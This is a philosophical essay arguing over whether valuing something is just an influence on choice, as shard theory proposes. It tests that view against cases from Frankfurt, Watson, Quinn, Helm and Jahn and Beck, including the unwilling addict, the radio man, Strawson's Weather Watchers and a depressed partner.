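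Habits have an object too. Driving to the swimming pool on a Saturday, Ana may take the turning for her office because she takes it five days a week. This influence favours one turning, and would probably go on favouring it for a while if the office burned down. Her friendship with Ben is more adaptable, since she finds another road to his house if the usual one is closed. The defender could also require that the influence work through the person's idea of the object and lead her to find new means when the old ones fail. The baby who turns round for the juice behind her meets this requirement, but her earlier rule of moving an arm towards any pouch in view does not, so that rule would no longer count as a value.

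Beliefs are harder to exclude, because they do their work inside the very planning that this requirement calls for. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, uses elementary decision theory to separate them from values. Each state of affairs that might result from an action gets an initial value, and each gets a probability. The desirability of the action is then

D(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the person does a, and V(s) is the value of that state. Say Ana is deciding whether to walk over to Ben's. Finding him in is worth 10 to her and finding him out is worth nothing. If she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he is in, the walk scores 8. If a neighbour tells her something that lowers the chance to 0.4, it scores 4. But it would also score 4 if the chance stayed at 0.8 and a quarrel had halved the value of seeing him.

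A single choice can't show whether a belief or a value has changed, but a range of choices can. Suppose Ana decides not to walk to Ben's house, either because they have quarrelled or because a neighbour has told her he is out. The quarrel would also make her less eager to answer when Ben rings, but the neighbour's news would not. If she wanted to leave a parcel without meeting him, the news would make her more likely to go. A belief can serve any goal, whereas a value continues to favour its object as beliefs change. Beliefs and values also go wrong in different ways. Lenman (2018), in *The Primacy of the Passions*, says that beliefs can misrepresent the world as well as conflict with one another, while the basic trouble with desires is only that they conflict.

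This separation is less clean than the formula suggests. To use the formula, someone must first list the possible states, and most everyday decisions don't come with such a list. Suppose Ben now uses a wheelchair. Ana chooses a restaurant for the two of them by comparing price and cuisine, and books one at the top of a flight of steps. She knows that steps are a problem for him, and would have chosen differently if anyone had mentioned them. Her beliefs are correct, and she places a high value on his being able to get in. But if she does this month after month, his other friends will start to doubt how much she cares about him.

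The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman has defended the idea that the way we set out a decision directly shows something about what we value. On a stronger version, the way a person divides up possibilities is part of her valuing, not merely a sign of it. The argument for the stronger version begins with a case where the division is only a sign. An engineer who builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes can fix its goal first, then work out which simplified map gives good results with little computing. A robot that only has to get out needs a flat map, while one that trims the hedges needs a map that includes their heights, so each map follows from the goal and adds nothing to it.

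The way people divide up their options does not follow from their present goals in this way. A woman who gave up vegetarianism years ago may still start reading every menu by sorting the dishes into those with meat and those without, and so choose a different dinner than if she had first sorted them by spiciness. Perhaps part of her still values not eating meat, in which case she could become more consistent either by changing how she reads menus or by becoming vegetarian again. But the sorting could equally be a leftover habit of attention. To decide between these, I would start by asking whether she ever feels uneasy about eating meat.

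Some ways of dividing up the world clearly have nothing to do with valuing. In 2018 Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Nobody would infer that French speakers value changes of direction more. Part of Ana's concern for Ben may well lie in which questions she asks when she plans an evening. That suits the influence view, which does not predict that values are stored as a list of scores. But a way of framing choices can also influence them without being a value.

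### The addict, the mother and the man with the radios

If an influence on choice has a fixed object, leads a person to find new means to it, and is not a belief, it is roughly what philosophers call a desire. The hard cases for the influence view are desires for things the person does not value.

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. He tries everything he can think of to overcome the craving, but he always fails. The craving is a very strong influence on choice, and it is not a mere reflex, since an addict may deliberate carefully about how to get the drug.

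Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. In Watson's view, the drowning does not get even a tiny positive entry in the mother's initial scale of values, so she is not weighing a slight value against the much greater value of her child's life.

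Watson's example of a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil involves a lasting influence, so it avoids the objection that a passing impulse is too brief to count. A celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence thinks he gives something up by abstaining. Watson's man thinks he loses nothing, although his desires may be just as strong and last just as long. This difference also counts against the suggestion that every desire carries a little value, because both men would then be giving something up. An upbringing can leave similar desires, as when someone remains averse to divorce in all circumstances but sees no justification for staying married.

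The man with the radios comes from Warren Quinn, who in 1993 imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. The man does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, that he acts intentionally. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. He has no further purpose in turning them on, and the prospect of a radio being on does not attract him. Quinn thought that this state gave the man no reason at all to turn on a radio.

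Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's verdict by imagining the man reflecting that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios, that it benefits nobody, and that the fact that he keeps doing it is no reason to do it. They think he can reasonably conclude only that he has no reason to go on. They add the principle that people have a reason, in the sense that bears on whether they are acting rationally, only if it would be rational for them to believe on reflection that they have it. Someone who thinks people can have reasons they couldn't discover by reflection will reject that principle. But Premise 2 doesn't depend on it, because the premise requires only that the man does not value having radios on.

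It is harder to say what Quinn's radio man lacks. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a disposition to feel attracted to what he does, and conclude that he therefore does not even desire to turn on radios. Watson's account suggests that he lacks a judgement that the activity is worthwhile. Frankfurt would ask whether he wants to be moved by his disposition to turn on radios. Quinn's description removes the feeling, the judgement and the endorsement together, so the example gives good evidence that he lacks something, but little help in identifying it.

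The remaining way to resist premise 2 is to explain away our verdicts. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* proposes that people intuitively picture their "true" desires as having no prior cause. A hungry man who is told that his empty stomach is releasing the hormone ghrelin, which affects his motivation by acting on his hypothalamus, may feel a little less that he himself wants food. So perhaps the addict's craving seems foreign to him only because we know about the chemistry.

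This may account for some of what people say about addiction, but it does not fit the other cases so well. Watson's squash player disowns his urge without any theory of where it came from, and parents who learn that hormones contribute to their love for their children do not usually disown the love. People seem to sort their desires by something other than how much they know about their causes.

### Wanting to want

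Frankfurt sorts desires by level. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and might sensibly make sure he can't. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire should actually move one to act.

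The unwilling addict has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to abstain, and a second-order volition to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who may have the same conflict but does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls this second addict a wanton, and counts all animals and very young children as wantons too. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but never considers whether to want it.

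In his account of persons and free will, Frankfurt noted that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. David Lewis built an account of valuing on a similar idea. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, reprinted from a 1989 symposium) defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict who desires his drug but does not desire to desire it therefore does not value it. Something counts as a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis wrote that the whole theory "reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology".

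To find out what someone desires to desire, Lenman imagines a pill that would cure his own mild short-sightedness but remove one of his likings. He would take it at once if it removed his weakness for lemonade, but he would go on wearing glasses if it removed his love of Britten's operas or of his friend Alice's company. Ana would presumably refuse a pill that ended her interest in Ben. The account also deals well with Barak, whose depression has taken away any wish to attend to his partner. As long as he wants to have that wish again, he still values the partnership, and wanting the wish back may influence his choices by leading him to see a doctor.

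Frankfurt's physician, however, is a counterexample to the simplest form of the account, because he desires to desire the drug but does not value it at all. The natural remedy is to count only second-order desires that people have for their own sake. This excludes the physician's desire, since he wants the craving only as a means to treating his patients. A similar restriction is needed for people who want to like golf because their boss plays it.

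Gilbert Harman's "Desired Desires" (1993) raises a different difficulty. Harman holds that to intend to do something is to intend that this very intention will lead one to do it. Every intention would then refer to itself, so an addict who sets out for his dealer would have a higher-order attitude in favour of what he is doing. If so, being higher-order isn't enough to distinguish valuing from craving. A defender of the higher-order account could answer that an intention's reference to itself is not a desire about one's desires, but would then need to say which higher-order attitudes matter, and why.

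### The authority of higher-order desires

Watson raised much the same question about Frankfurt's view in 1975. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Why should the addict's desire to be rid of his craving represent where he stands, when the craving is just as much his? He could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them won. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question about that desire.

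Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply was either weak or an admission that the important notion is commitment rather than order. If being decisive just means refusing to consider higher-order desires, then stopping is arbitrary. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thought they usually do this by asking which course is most worth pursuing, and only then want the corresponding desire to prevail.

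In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that Lewis's account is arbitrary. If valuing is a desire about a desire, it is unclear why it should be a second-order desire and not a third-order or ninth-order one. One reason to choose the second order is that people sometimes wish they valued things that they don't, as when someone regrets being indifferent to music. If valuing is desiring to desire, that wish is a third-order desire, so the account can distinguish it from valuing. If valuing were instead one's highest-order desire, whatever its order, anyone who wholeheartedly wished to value music would already value it.

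That explains why Lewis might stop at two, but not why second-order desires should have authority over first-order ones. In his contribution to the symposium, Smith argues that they may not. He finds constantly grinning people annoying, and would readily give up this dislike if given a method and a motive. His concern for justice is different, and one might explain the difference by saying that he dislikes the thought of himself without it. But if he cared only for himself, he might equally dislike the thought of himself caring about justice. As Smith and colleagues present it, each attitude supports itself but gains no justification from doing so.

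An attitude can have authority in the sense that it represents the person who has it, or in the sense that it is justified, and the two are easy to confuse. Smith's egoist may well be unjustified in valuing only himself, but he does seem to do so, and an account of valuing should allow for that. The influence view requires only the first kind of authority, which higher-order desires might have even if they justify nothing.

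According to Lenman, people's first-order desires are a mess and always will be. He wants both to keep writing his paper and to go home and watch the snooker, or both to be a rebel and to enjoy respectability. Reflection doesn't remove such desires, but it can make a person's endorsements of them tolerably coherent. He thinks higher-order desires are special because these coherent endorsements can guide a life in a way that the mess of first-order desires can't.

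This does answer Watson in functional terms, since it rests on what higher-order desires do. But it depends on the claim that people's higher-order desires are more orderly than their first-order ones. A man with a strict upbringing may have a coherent set of second-order desires to be rid of his love of dancing, all left over from parents he no longer agrees with. His love of dancing could then represent him better than his wish to lose it. Lenman allows that endorsement may break down under further reflection, so he could reply that this man's endorsement will break down. We would then have to wait to find out what the man values, or judge how he would reflect at his best.

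Watson's own proposal defines a person's values without using levels. They are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These make up her valuational system, while her motivational system is whatever actually moves her. She acts unfreely when the two differ. The moment must be cool because some desires affect her judgement while they last, making what she craves seem worthwhile. Watson still connects valuing to influence, since he says that if someone were never inclined to act on an alleged value, that would count against her having it.

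Twelve years later, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson conceded that this made valuing too much a matter of judgement. People can wholeheartedly embrace a course of action that they do not judge best. Someone might love a risky sport such as climbing, think that on the whole she would do better to spend her weekends differently, and still go climbing without regret. Like the unwilling addict, she acts against her judgement of what is best, but she does so wholeheartedly. The concession helps the influence view because it removes the simplest rival explanation of what the addict lacks. The climber and the music lover in Zhang, who judges death metal good but has no use for it, together suggest that valuing something and judging it worthwhile can each occur without the other.

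### Policies and other shards

In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in her policies. A policy is a general intention, such as to buckle up whenever one drives, and the policies that interest him concern what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do. Ana might have a policy of giving weight to Ben's needs when she plans her holidays, and of giving none to the flashes of envy she feels when he does well. The envy may still affect her, but she does not count it in favour of anything when she deliberates. Similarly, the unwilling addict has a policy of not treating his craving as a reason to take the drug, even though he often breaks this policy.

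Policies offer a better reply to Watson than bare second-order desires do, because they settle how much competing desires count rather than just adding to their number. They also tie a person's life together over time. Ana can book a train for August because she can rely on still caring about the visit then, and in August she can explain why she booked it. Lenman thinks that his own point about coherence, or something very close to it, is part of Bratman's account.

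A person can nevertheless have a policy of giving weight to something he does not value. Suppose an executor promised his dying uncle that he would keep up the rose garden. For years he gives the roses weight in his plans and refuses to count his boredom as a reason to stop, but he doesn't care about roses. Bratman's defenders can reply that he values keeping his word, and that the policy about roses is only a means to that. This seems right, but it means that Bratman's account, like Lewis's, must be restricted to attitudes that people hold for their own sake. Conversely, a small child may treasure a blanket long before she has any policy about what to treat as a reason. Either she does not value the blanket, which some philosophers would accept, or policies are only one of several ways of valuing.

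Pope and Turner could stay closest to their original view by making reflective endorsement part of valuing something. They already say that someone reflectively endorses a value when her other shards bid for keeping it. The addict's concern for his health and family would bid for getting rid of the drug shard, so he would not value the drug. Quinn's description doesn't suggest that the man has other shards that favour his disposition to turn on radios. This repair requires neither a separate faculty of judgement nor a different kind of desire.

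But the repair also inherits the earlier difficulties. Suppose an addict sees his friends only when they take the drug together. His friendship shard may bid for keeping the drug shard because he would be lonely without it. This support is no better than the physician's reason for wanting a craving, and a workable version of the repair would have to exclude it. Watson's question also applies, since the other shards are just more influences and it isn't obvious why their support should settle the matter. Pope and Turner expect shards that plan ahead to gain control over those that merely react, but this is a prediction about power. The unwilling addict's far-sighted shards have failed to gain control, yet they still seem to represent where he stands. If so, it must be because they organise his whole life, the role that Lenman and Bratman describe, and not because they are stronger or more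 numerous.

### "Value" as a technical term

Pope and Turner could accept the argument and still use "value" for any context-dependent influence on decisions, as long as they say so. Scientists often give ordinary words new meanings. In physics, for example, a porter who carries a suitcase along a level corridor at constant speed does no work on it, even though carrying it is tiring. Using "value" this way would group donut cravings with friendships, which may be sensible if both develop by the same learning process. It would also let researchers describe an influence before anyone has decided whether the person endorses it.

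The drawback is that the claim becomes a stipulation and no longer explains the attitude that Ana had all along. Findings about "values" in the technical sense also don't automatically apply to values in the ordinary sense. For example, training that reliably produces "values" of a chosen sort might, by the technical standard, have produced a population of unwilling addicts. The technical definition of "work" doesn't cause this problem in physics, because nobody uses it to decide whether a porter deserves a rest. A technical definition of "value" is more likely to mislead, since people want to know about values largely because of what the ordinary word means.

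### What survives

The argument refutes the thin version of the influence view, on which any influence that favours a thing is enough for valuing it. It does not refute a more demanding version, on which a person values a thing when an influence in her favours it across changes in her beliefs and in the alternatives, when she or her other influences support that influence for its own sake, and when this support helps to organise her plans over time. These conditions all concern what states do and how they interact, so someone who accepts them can still hold that valuing is a matter of function, though not that a single mechanism could be a value by itself.

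Watson adds another condition that fits this pattern. A craving gives the addict a reason of sorts to satisfy it, because it torments him, but that is only a reason to be rid of it, so a tranquilliser would do as well. If Ana wants to see Ben because she misses him, a drug that stopped her missing him would not give her what she wants. One can test for this difference by offering people a choice between satisfying the desire and removing it, without first asking what they judge to be good.

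Quinn's man is a hard test for the repaired view. Suppose he now wants to go on being someone who turns on radios, and wants this for no further purpose. He has a policy of giving silent radios weight when he plans his week, he defends it against the demands of his job, and he would refuse a pill that cured him. He still sees nothing good about a radio's being on, and feels nothing when he hears one start. Some people will say that he now values turning on radios, as others value collecting bus tickets, and for them the repaired view is enough. Others will see only a better organised compulsion. They will have to say whether he lacks an emotion, a conscious feeling or a judgement that radios are worth turning on, and whether the missing state can itself be explained entirely by what it does.

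## Caring as a pattern of emotion, attention and deliberation

Even when Quinn's man has policies about radios and would refuse a cure, he feels nothing when a radio comes on, so his choices are influenced without any emotion behind the influence. In other cases, people feel plenty of emotion, but there is little or no influence on their choices. If anyone in such a case values something, valuing does not require an influence on choice, and the reduction fails whatever further conditions are placed on that influence.

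Some concern for the dead seems not to influence choice, though much of it does. Suppose Ana's grandmother died ten years ago. Ana still bakes her grandmother's plum cake every September, and contradicts an uncle who says the old woman was mean. Her hope that her grandmother was not frightened on her last night in hospital is a purer case of caring without an influence on choice, because nothing Ana could choose would make any difference to that. Grief may be similar. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, cites Michael Cholbi's view that we grieve for the loss of the relationship as it used to be, and no choice will bring that relationship back.

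Still, Ana's hope about one night is part of her attachment to her grandmother, which shows in the cake and the argument with the uncle. A real counterexample needs a concern that bears on no choice at all. Suppose Omar reads about a Roman ship that sank off Sicily and comes to care whether the crew reached the shore. He would have thrown them a rope, but almost anyone would have, including people who have never heard of the ship, so his concern can't consist in his willingness to help. His concern may lead him to read on, but that choice serves his knowing the crew's fate, not their survival, and he might even prefer not to know.

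In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson (1995) imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the surface of their planet who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, but they are physically incapable of behaviour and have no dispositions to behave. One of them may long for sunshine all morning and be delighted when the clouds part. Strawson was attacking philosophers who treat publicly observable behaviour as primary in their accounts of the mind. He thinks conscious experience is what distinguishes minds from other things.

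The quickest reply is that a Watcher who longs for sun would act to get it if it could. But a Watcher with arms and a cloud-clearing machine would be a very different creature, and it is unclear what determines how it would use its arms. The natural answer is that it would clear the clouds because it wants sun. In that case, the desire explains the imagined choice, and the actual Watcher already has that desire.

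The Watcher would still be disappointed by the rain even if it made no choices in its head, such as which cloud to watch or whether to think of something else when the rain sets in. We can suppose that its attention always moves without a decision, as ours does at a sudden bang.

People who regard the influence view as a discovery have a better answer. A Watcher's longing need not be the state that humans are in when they value something, just as a clear, drinkable liquid on another planet need not be water. That is fair, but the Watcher is like Ana in its emotions, its felt concern and its judgement that sunshine is worth having, and it lacks only the tendency to choose. Anyone who denies that it values sunshine needs to explain why this one difference outweighs the three similarities.

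### Being exposed to how something fares

Samuel Scheffler objects that theories which identify valuing with a single belief or desire leave out emotional vulnerability. On his own account, as Jahn and Beck set it out, a person who values something believes that it is good or worthy, is open to a range of emotions about it as circumstances change, tends to feel that these emotions are merited, and tends to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, Ana might believe that her friendship with Ben is good, feel low when he loses his job, feel that her low mood is warranted, and treat his interview on Tuesday as a reason to keep Monday evening free.

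Choice enters this account only through deliberation. A Watcher could have the belief, the emotions and the sense that they are merited, but would never face a decision in which to use the reasons. But Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" the four elements, so some of them might accompany valuing without being part of it. He even allows that believing a thing valuable may partly consist in believing that one's emotions about it are merited, in which case the belief in its value could be dropped as a separate element.

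Elizabeth Anderson ties valuing more closely to action. On her view, valuing has standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct, and a person who values something should act in ways that express its importance, for instance by entering into a relationship with it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that the responses must be consistent with one another. Parents who were proud of their children's achievements but felt only indifference or regret when the children were in danger would not value their children. Piper agrees with Anderson that people who value something are disposed to act on it, but does not think that a failure or inability to act shows that they don't value it. Her view therefore allows that the Watchers could value things.

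A small child would struggle to meet the requirements of these accounts. Agnieszka Jaworska's is less demanding, since she treats caring as a compound of simpler emotions, emotional tendencies and desires that unfolds over time as circumstances change. A toddler who treasures her blanket has no policies about it and perhaps no opinion of its worth. But on Jaworska's account, it can be enough for caring that she is upset when the blanket goes into the wash, relieved when it comes out, and cross with the brother who hides it.

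*Valuings as Sentiments* (2026), by Rossi and a co-author, treats valuing something as having one of several sentiments towards it, rather than as a single kind of state. There are then as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment, and caring is only one of them. This account fits cases that an account based on caring alone does not. For example, a chess player may have great respect for a rival's play without minding how the rival's life goes. A reductionist would then have to reduce respect, love and each of the other sentiments separately to an influence on choice.

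Emotion alone does not separate what people value for its own sake from what they merely use. Gaus, in *Value and Justification* (1990), understands valuing as caring for, prizing or cherishing something, and thinks this attitude comes before any talk of things being valuable. He holds that a person values a thing for its own sake if and only if they have a lasting tendency to feel positive emotion towards it. Tenen objects that people also have emotions about mere tools. Someone whose newly repaired car breaks down may scowl at it and slam the bonnet, even if they have a second car.

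In *Emotions and Motivation*, Bennett Helm distinguishes an emotion's target, formal object and focus. When his children track mud into the house and he gets angry with them, they are the target of his anger. Anger presents its target as offensive, just as fear presents its target as dangerous, and Helm calls this characteristic evaluation the emotion's formal object. The mud is offensive only because he cares about having a clean house, so the clean house is the focus of his anger. Similarly, the car is the target of the driver's fury, but the focus may be getting to work on time.

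The focus ties different emotions together. If Helm is angry about the mud, he should also worry about whether he can clean it up before his dinner guests arrive, and feel relieved if he does and embarrassed if he doesn't. He should also notice dirt and want to do something about it, such as buy a doormat. In his account, for something to matter to a person is for it to be the focus of a pattern of emotions and desires that is both projectible and rational. "Projectible" means that the pattern carries over to new and merely possible situations, so one can predict from his worry that he will be relieved if he cleans up in time. "Rational" means that the person ought to have the responses that fit the pattern, though occasional lapses don't break it.

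Pleasures are an awkward case for this account. Tenen points out that someone may value a pleasure for its own sake yet feel only excitement beforehand and disappointment if it doesn't come. Helm can accept a very short pattern for a pleasure and a long one for a friend, but then we can learn little from a pattern's length about whether someone values a thing for its own sake.

Helm's account also gives the Watchers less support than one might expect. He thinks that what matters to people is worthy of action as well as attention, and that someone whom fear never or rarely moved to act might not be capable of fear at all. A philosopher can therefore put emotion at the centre of caring without accepting that caring is possible without action. That conclusion requires Piper's further claim that an inability to act is no evidence against caring.

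Helm's earlier paper *Freedom of the Heart* describes Martin, an executive who works long hours and is often away. Martin comes to see only intellectually that he and his children are missing something, and is troubled that he feels no great loss. He resolves to spend more time at home, but finds it a chore. Martin nearly meets every condition of the repaired influence view. Something in him favours time with his family, he endorses it, and it shapes his plans. Yet he doesn't care about his daughter's football until he looks forward to her matches, dreads a late goal by the other side and gets angry with the referee.

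Helm's spurned parent is Martin's opposite. He cares about his child, wishes he did not care so much, and goes on caring, so caring does not require the endorsement that the repaired view requires. Helm reserves "valuing" for caring about what one cares about, which is similar to Frankfurt's higher-order desires. He concludes that dogs and cats care about things but value nothing. In the broader sense of valuing that fits Ana, the spurned parent surely values his child. It is less clear whether Martin already values his family, but if he does, he does not value them in the way that Ana values Ben.

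### Barak at three stages

Barak, the depressed man who says that he still values his partnership with Abby, is a harder case than the Watchers because people like him exist. Jahn and Beck use him to distinguish their two accounts. On the surface-account, valuing something is only having the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree. On the layer-account, it is being in a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, whether that state is cognitive, like a belief, or conative, like a desire.

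The dispositions characteristic of valuing something depend on what is valued. For nature, they might include sadness at seeing it destroyed and support for laws that protect it. A person may not have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree, either because they have too few of them or because the ones they have are too weak.

At first, Barak works to resolve tensions, shares in Abby's ups and downs and takes her needs seriously. He values the partnership on both accounts.

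Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with close friends and develops health problems. He begins to forget what Abby needs, and sometimes lacks the strength to work through a quarrel. When they talk about it, he tells her he still values what they have. Supporters of the layer-account can readily accept this, because his word and some of his old dispositions are evidence for it. Supporters of the surface-account may disagree about whether he has dropped below the threshold, or say that he values the partnership to some extent.

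Once he is severely depressed, little more than his word remains, and only the layer-account can still count him as valuing the partnership.

The reply that depression only masks Barak's dispositions depends on which conditions we include in describing them. Suppose that when Barak is well, there is a 0.9 chance that he gives weight to Abby's needs when they come up, and that depression lowers this to 0.1. While depressed, he lacks the disposition to give her needs weight when they come up, but he has the disposition to give them weight when they come up and he is not depressed. Jahn and Beck think the disposition he lacks is the one that matters for valuing, but they admit that people can dispute this. They add that one could change the example so that Barak is merely worn down by life rather than clinically depressed.

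If we could describe a disposition using any condition we liked, it would be too easy to claim that the disposition was masked. Ana would count as valuing stamps, because she would give weight to them if she were a stamp collector. One way to prevent this is to ask how selective the change is. Depression typically dulls a person's response to food, work and music as well as to their partner, which suggests that something is interfering with attachments that are still there. If Barak had become indifferent only to Abby, and was as lively as ever with his sister, we would not be justified in saying that his attachment to Abby was masked.

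Barak's recovery would provide better evidence than his word. A second man, Tomas, could be just as depressed as Barak and say the same thing about his own partner just as sincerely. Suppose both men take a drug that works. Barak's concern for Abby returns within days, without his having to get to know her again, while Tomas becomes cheerful but has no interest in his partner. The most likely explanation is that something survived in Barak that Tomas had already lost before treatment. If so, the layer-account better describes the two men while they were ill, but the case also shows that a sincere assertion may be weak evidence.

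Philosophers have had much the same dispute about belief. Jahn and Beck describe a teacher who sincerely says that boys and girls can be equally good at maths, but consistently overrates the boys. Eric Schwitzgebel, who takes beliefs to be sets of dispositions, thinks there is no clear answer to whether she believes what she says. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think beliefs are stored representations. In their view she has two, one she uses when she reflects and another that guides how she treats her pupils.

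Jahn and Beck think that the answer to such disputes depends largely on what we want the concept for. Cognitive scientists may want inner states that explain behaviour, whereas Abby wants to know how Barak will act when it matters. But choosing an account of valuing by what we want it for has an odd consequence. A man might adopt the surface-account because he prizes honest self-examination, apply it to himself, and discover that he hardly ever examines himself and so, by that account, does not value it.

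### Widening the role

A functionalist can draw on all this without giving up on reduction. Jahn and Beck use the term "thin-dispositionalism" for accounts that identify an attitude with a single behavioural disposition, and they doubt that valuing is that simple. The obvious way to repair the influence view is to define valuing by more of its effects than its influence on choice.

In the earlier example of Ana's free evening, her friendship with Ben made a bid that depended only on her situation:

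b = f(c)

Here c is the context and b is the bid. A wider role takes in how she believes Ben is doing, and has several outputs:

(a, e, w, b) = F(c, h)

where h is how he seems to be faring, a is how much attention she pays to him, e is what she feels about it, and w is the weight that his needs have when she deliberates. The same news can then have different effects in different contexts. If Ben is ill and Ana is at home, all four outputs may be strong. If she is on a plane with no way of reaching him, b is zero, but she will still worry.

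A Weather Watcher's b is always zero, and it qualifies through attention and emotion. Depression does something else to Barak, since it shrinks every output at once. If it cuts each of them to a tenth, widening the role does not help, because he is missing the whole of it and not just the part about choice. His case calls for a different functionalist idea, which David Lewis applied to pain in 1980. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and has no tendency to make him groan. The madman is still in pain, Lewis argued, because he is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in people. Similarly, Barak may still be in the state that produced his concern for Abby when he was well. (Lewis's idea would not help a Watcher, because nothing affects behaviour in any member of its species.)

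A functionalist who wants to count both Barak and the Watcher therefore has to widen the role and let a state count as valuing even when it is not currently playing that role. The state must also be one that we could find. Jahn and Beck doubt that any one part of a person could be the basis of all the dispositions that go with valuing. If Ana's attention to Ben, her worry and her Saturday phone calls have separate causes in her brain, then her valuing him is a pattern in her life as a whole, and no mechanism inside her is identical with it.

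Adding emotions does not automatically exclude cravings either. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may be terrified of running out, relieved when the dealer arrives, and furious with anyone who gets in the way. That looks much like the pattern Helm describes, but the focus of the addict's emotions seems to be different. Once cured, he would not mind if the dealer's stock burned, which suggests that his own relief was what mattered to him all along. The spurned parent would mind very much if his child came to harm, even if they never spoke again. But if people can have emotions focused on something without valuing it, functionalists will need a further condition, which Helm thinks he can supply.

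### Causes or reasons

Helm denies that causes alone hold the pattern together. One opponent, Jesse Prinz, describes a sentiment such as liking as a disposition to have certain emotions. On Prinz's view, if you like something, dealing with it should cause you joy or other good feelings. Helm replies that if he drops his prized Ming vase and it shatters, joy would hardly be appropriate. This is a good objection to Prinz's formula but not to functionalism, because a more careful formula can specify joy when the vase is safe, fear when it wobbles and distress when it breaks, which is the purpose of the variable h.

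His deeper argument uses an example from Julia Annas. Mary is courteous to her colleagues, but she humiliates waiters and screams at her son's football coach. Suppose a colleague persuades her that everyone deserves respect. She now judges, apparently sincerely, that she ought to respect waiters too, and she can tell when she isn't doing so. But she keeps humiliating them and doesn't feel bad about it.

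Helm considers two ways Prinz could describe what has gone wrong. Mary might have a disposition to feel bad that fails to operate, but her failures are too widespread for that to be plausible. Or her judgement might misdescribe her sentiments, because she really cares only about politeness to her social equals. It then seems she should drop the judgement to match her feelings. Helm thinks this is plainly wrong, and that she should change her feelings. If Mary had instead started out respecting everyone and a clever egoist had talked her out of it, her stubborn discomfort would be a reason to doubt the new judgement. Helm argues that emotions and judgements can correct each other, and that a list of what causes what leaves out which of them is at fault.

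A functionalist can include much of this correction in the role. In many people, noticing a clash between judgement and feeling causes discomfort, which leads them to reconsider one or the other. Helm's own account of how Martin could change also relies on causes. At first Martin cheers at his daughter's matches because he thinks a good father should, and this only simulates joy. With practice, the desire to put on the right emotion may disappear, so that the goal itself makes him cheer. On this account, this change of cause turns the simulation into real joy.

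But Mary may have no tendency to reconsider anything, even though she ought to. The causal description of Mary doesn't seem to include that "ought". The functionalist can say that it is a standard we apply to people who care about things, not part of what caring is. We apply similar standards to belief, since someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it is shut ought to give up one of those beliefs. Many philosophers accept a functional account of belief anyway, but if the "ought" defeats functionalism about caring, it should defeat functionalism about belief too.

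Helm would probably accept that result. He follows Donald Davidson in holding that we have to understand mental capacities in general in terms of rationality, so for him a set of states to which no standards of rationality applied would not be a mind. Anyone who rejects Davidson's principle can agree with Helm about Mary and still think that her caring, such as it is, consists in what her states do.

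We can also explain the pattern without requiring emotions to cohere. A wobbling vase is a reason for fear, and its coming to rest is a reason for relief. Someone who watches the vase and responds to each reason as it arises will feel fear and then relief because of how the reasons are connected. On this account, caring consists of two dispositions, to attend to a thing and to respond to the reasons it provides, which explains why such different emotions belong to one attitude. The account is simpler than Helm's and probably closer to how worry and relief come about, but a thorough reductionist would also have to explain responding to reasons in causal terms.

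### The price of a wider role

Pope and Turner could accept the wider role and keep much of their theory. Valuing would still depend on context and could come from a history of reward. The learning that led Ana to ring Ben could also have led her to wonder how he is. But they would have to drop their claim that an influence on decisions is the right type of thing to be a value, because such an influence would be one of several effects of valuing, and a Watcher would lack it.

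Choices would also become a poorer guide to what someone values. An observer could estimate the size of Ana's bids by watching how she spends her evenings, but would learn little about whether she worries on the plane. A shard as simple as a thermostat could not be a value on its own, since a thermostat is not relieved when the room warms up. The same goes for the maze network that Turner's group studied. Its channels steer it towards the cheese, but as far as anyone knows it has no state that works like disappointment when the cheese is out of reach. A functionalist would count the network as caring about cheese only if it had such states, and would then have to decide whether those states must also be felt.

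## Caring as what an influence feels like from the inside

Pope and Turner answer the question of how caring comes to be felt in one sentence of their definition of values. They say that valuing a friendship is what it feels like "from the inside" to be an algorithm with a certain influence on its decisions, such as making it more likely to spend time with the friend.

The claim that caring is what an influence feels like from the inside doesn't quite fit their own definition. Under that definition, Ana's valuing of her friendship with Ben is the influence itself, not what the influence feels like. She still values the friendship in dreamless sleep, when she feels nothing, so the definition must be the better guide to what valuing is. The claim makes more sense if it is about felt concern, so that Ana's concern for Ben is how the influence appears to her when it is active.

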